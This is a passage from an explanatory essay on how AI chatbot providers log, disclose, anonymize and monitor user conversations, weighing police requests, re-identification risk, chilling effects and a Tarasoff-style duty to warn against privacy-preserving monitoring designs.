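OpenAI's total rose elevenfold in 18 months. In late 2025 it provided data for 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, covering 84 accounts, but for only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both requests for conversations and for seven of the 20 requests for account details. These figures leave out US national security requests, which Anthropic reports separately, a year late and only as a range (0 to 99 for 2024).

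The copyright case therefore exposed far more people's conversations than the police requests did. Providers also report much more on their own initiative than police request. OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

### What removing names achieves

Removing names from a log prevents a curious employee from looking up a neighbor and forces anyone else to do some work, but that work is now cheap. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to identify nine scientists from redacted interviews, at a cost of a few dollars per person. Running it on a million people would cost millions of dollars and fail on many of them, but a stalker or an opposing lawyer who cares about one person can easily afford it.

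Lermen and colleagues point out that the only generally effective way to protect "anonymized" tables of data was not to release them, and argue that ordinary text deserves similar caution. However, a redacted chat does not necessarily reveal who wrote it.

Many conversations, such as a request for a pasta recipe, contain nothing that points to a particular person. A provider struggles to find one banned user among millions because the target is so rare, and the same rarity protects an ordinary user whose style someone is trying to match across 20 million conversations.

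Numbering each conversation separately, instead of giving each person one number, would avoid AOL's mistake. This protects users less than it used to, since Wang and colleagues could often tell that two conversations came from the same person, even from the chatbot's answers alone. It also doesn't protect users when a conversation contains a full address.

### Whether people hold back

People who think someone is watching may avoid asking about legitimate subjects. The best evidence for this *chilling effect* comes from studies of how people behaved after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Jonathon Penney found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20–30% after the leaks. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people in 11 countries searched Google less for terms they thought might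 get them into trouble with the US government.

Surveys are weaker evidence than those studies of actual behavior because they rely on what people say they do. In a 2013 PEN America survey of American writers, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. People with strong views on surveillance may have been more likely to answer.

None of this shows how people react to a chatbot provider, which can close an account but can't arrest anyone. Some evidence suggests that users don't hold back much. WildChat's users had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, yet Mollaeefar and colleagues cite a study that found many private details in them. Gross, who used to audit online platforms and reads privacy policies closely, admits telling Claude things Gross wouldn't say out loud.

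But averages could hide an effect on the people with the most to lose, such as someone who is in the country illegally or whose abusive partner is a police officer. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing how often people raise sensitive subjects before and after a widely reported police referral, but only the providers have the data.

### The case for monitoring, and the duty to warn

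Supporters of monitoring point out that the victims of misuse are ordinary people too. The people who receive our operator's courier emails never agreed to be put at risk to protect his privacy. Anthropic adds that some misuse involves stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. In those cases, monitoring protects the customer being monitored.

The argument is strongest when someone's life is at risk. Supporters can cite the Florida man police arrested after OpenAI reported his threats. They can also cite the attack in Tumbler Ridge, before which OpenAI had banned the attacker's first account without reporting it.

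American law has faced a similar question with therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could have identified. The campus police briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality.

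Extending this duty to AI companies is difficult, even if a written threat is no less serious when a machine receives it, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients and can ask them questions, while a provider's reviewer sees text from a stranger. Suppose that 10,000 users in a month describe wanting to hurt a particular person, and ten of them will try. If the provider reported them all, 9,990 people would face a police inquiry over something they were never going to do. If it reported only those who also mentioned a date or a weapon, it might report 100 people, including six of the ten attackers, so 94 reports would be mistaken and four attackers would be missed.

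A strict duty could also have perverse effects. A company that risked a lawsuit for staying silent, but not for a false alarm, would report too much. If the duty covered only threats the company had seen, the company might choose not to look for them. And some people with violent thoughts would stop mentioning them to a chatbot, including a few it might have persuaded to get help.

### Ways to lower the cost

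**Aggregate analysis.** In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarizes conversations without identifying details, groups similar summaries and describes each group. Employees see a group's description only if the group contains enough different users. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search engines, though their individual conversations looked harmless. To ban such a network, a company has to trace the group back to its accounts, so the process can't be fully anonymous. Our operator would probably escape notice, because his six accounts would either fall below the minimum group size or be grouped with thousands of honest users writing about parcels.

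Deleting conversations after 30 days leaves less for courts and thieves to obtain. But a user who waits 31 days between the steps of a scheme never has two of them in the log at once, and investigators lose the evidence when a tip arrives months later. A provider can partly make up for this by keeping banned users' records for longer, which helps it recognize them if they return. OpenAI will also preserve a user's data for 90 days at the request of police who are seeking a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again.

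A provider could check each session automatically and look at a user's wider history only if a session seemed suspicious, which would leave most people's histories unexamined. In Isak and Dressman's test, judging sessions separately caught about 75 attacks, while Magnet caught 126 by combining them. This approach could catch at most those 75, so it would miss at least 40% of the attacks Magnet found.

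Two new systems let software search conversations that the provider's employees can't read. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can store its logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic and sends any warnings to the business, whose staff review them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also reports the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI without revealing the text.

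An investigator who gets only a category and a severity level can't compare a prompt with posts on X, as OpenAI did with Rybar's tweets. The arrangement also depends on the customer being honest, because a criminal business would be reviewing the warnings about itself. In serious cases, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer after written notice, and then have people read the content its classifiers flag (its developer documentation calls this "Safety Retention"). The notice lets an innocent customer object, but it also gives a guilty one time to leave.

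Both systems are for businesses. While Anthropic introduces its version, it also lets some eligible companies use its newest widely available model with no data retention, according to its *Covered Models*. A bank can therefore get stronger protection for its spreadsheets than a person on an ordinary plan gets for questions about an illness. Extending separated access to consumers would be harder because they have no security team to review a warning, and the person using the account may be the suspect.

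Independent auditors could check who opened which conversations, whether the provider deleted data on time, and how often its flags were wrong. This wouldn't weaken detection, but the auditors would have to read some private conversations. They could estimate the share of flags that were correct, to within about five percentage points, by checking a random sample of 400. Measuring how many misusers the provider missed would be far more intrusive. If one user in 10,000 were a misuser and the detector caught three-quarters of them, an auditor would have to read the histories of about 40,000 unflagged people to find one missed misuser, on average.
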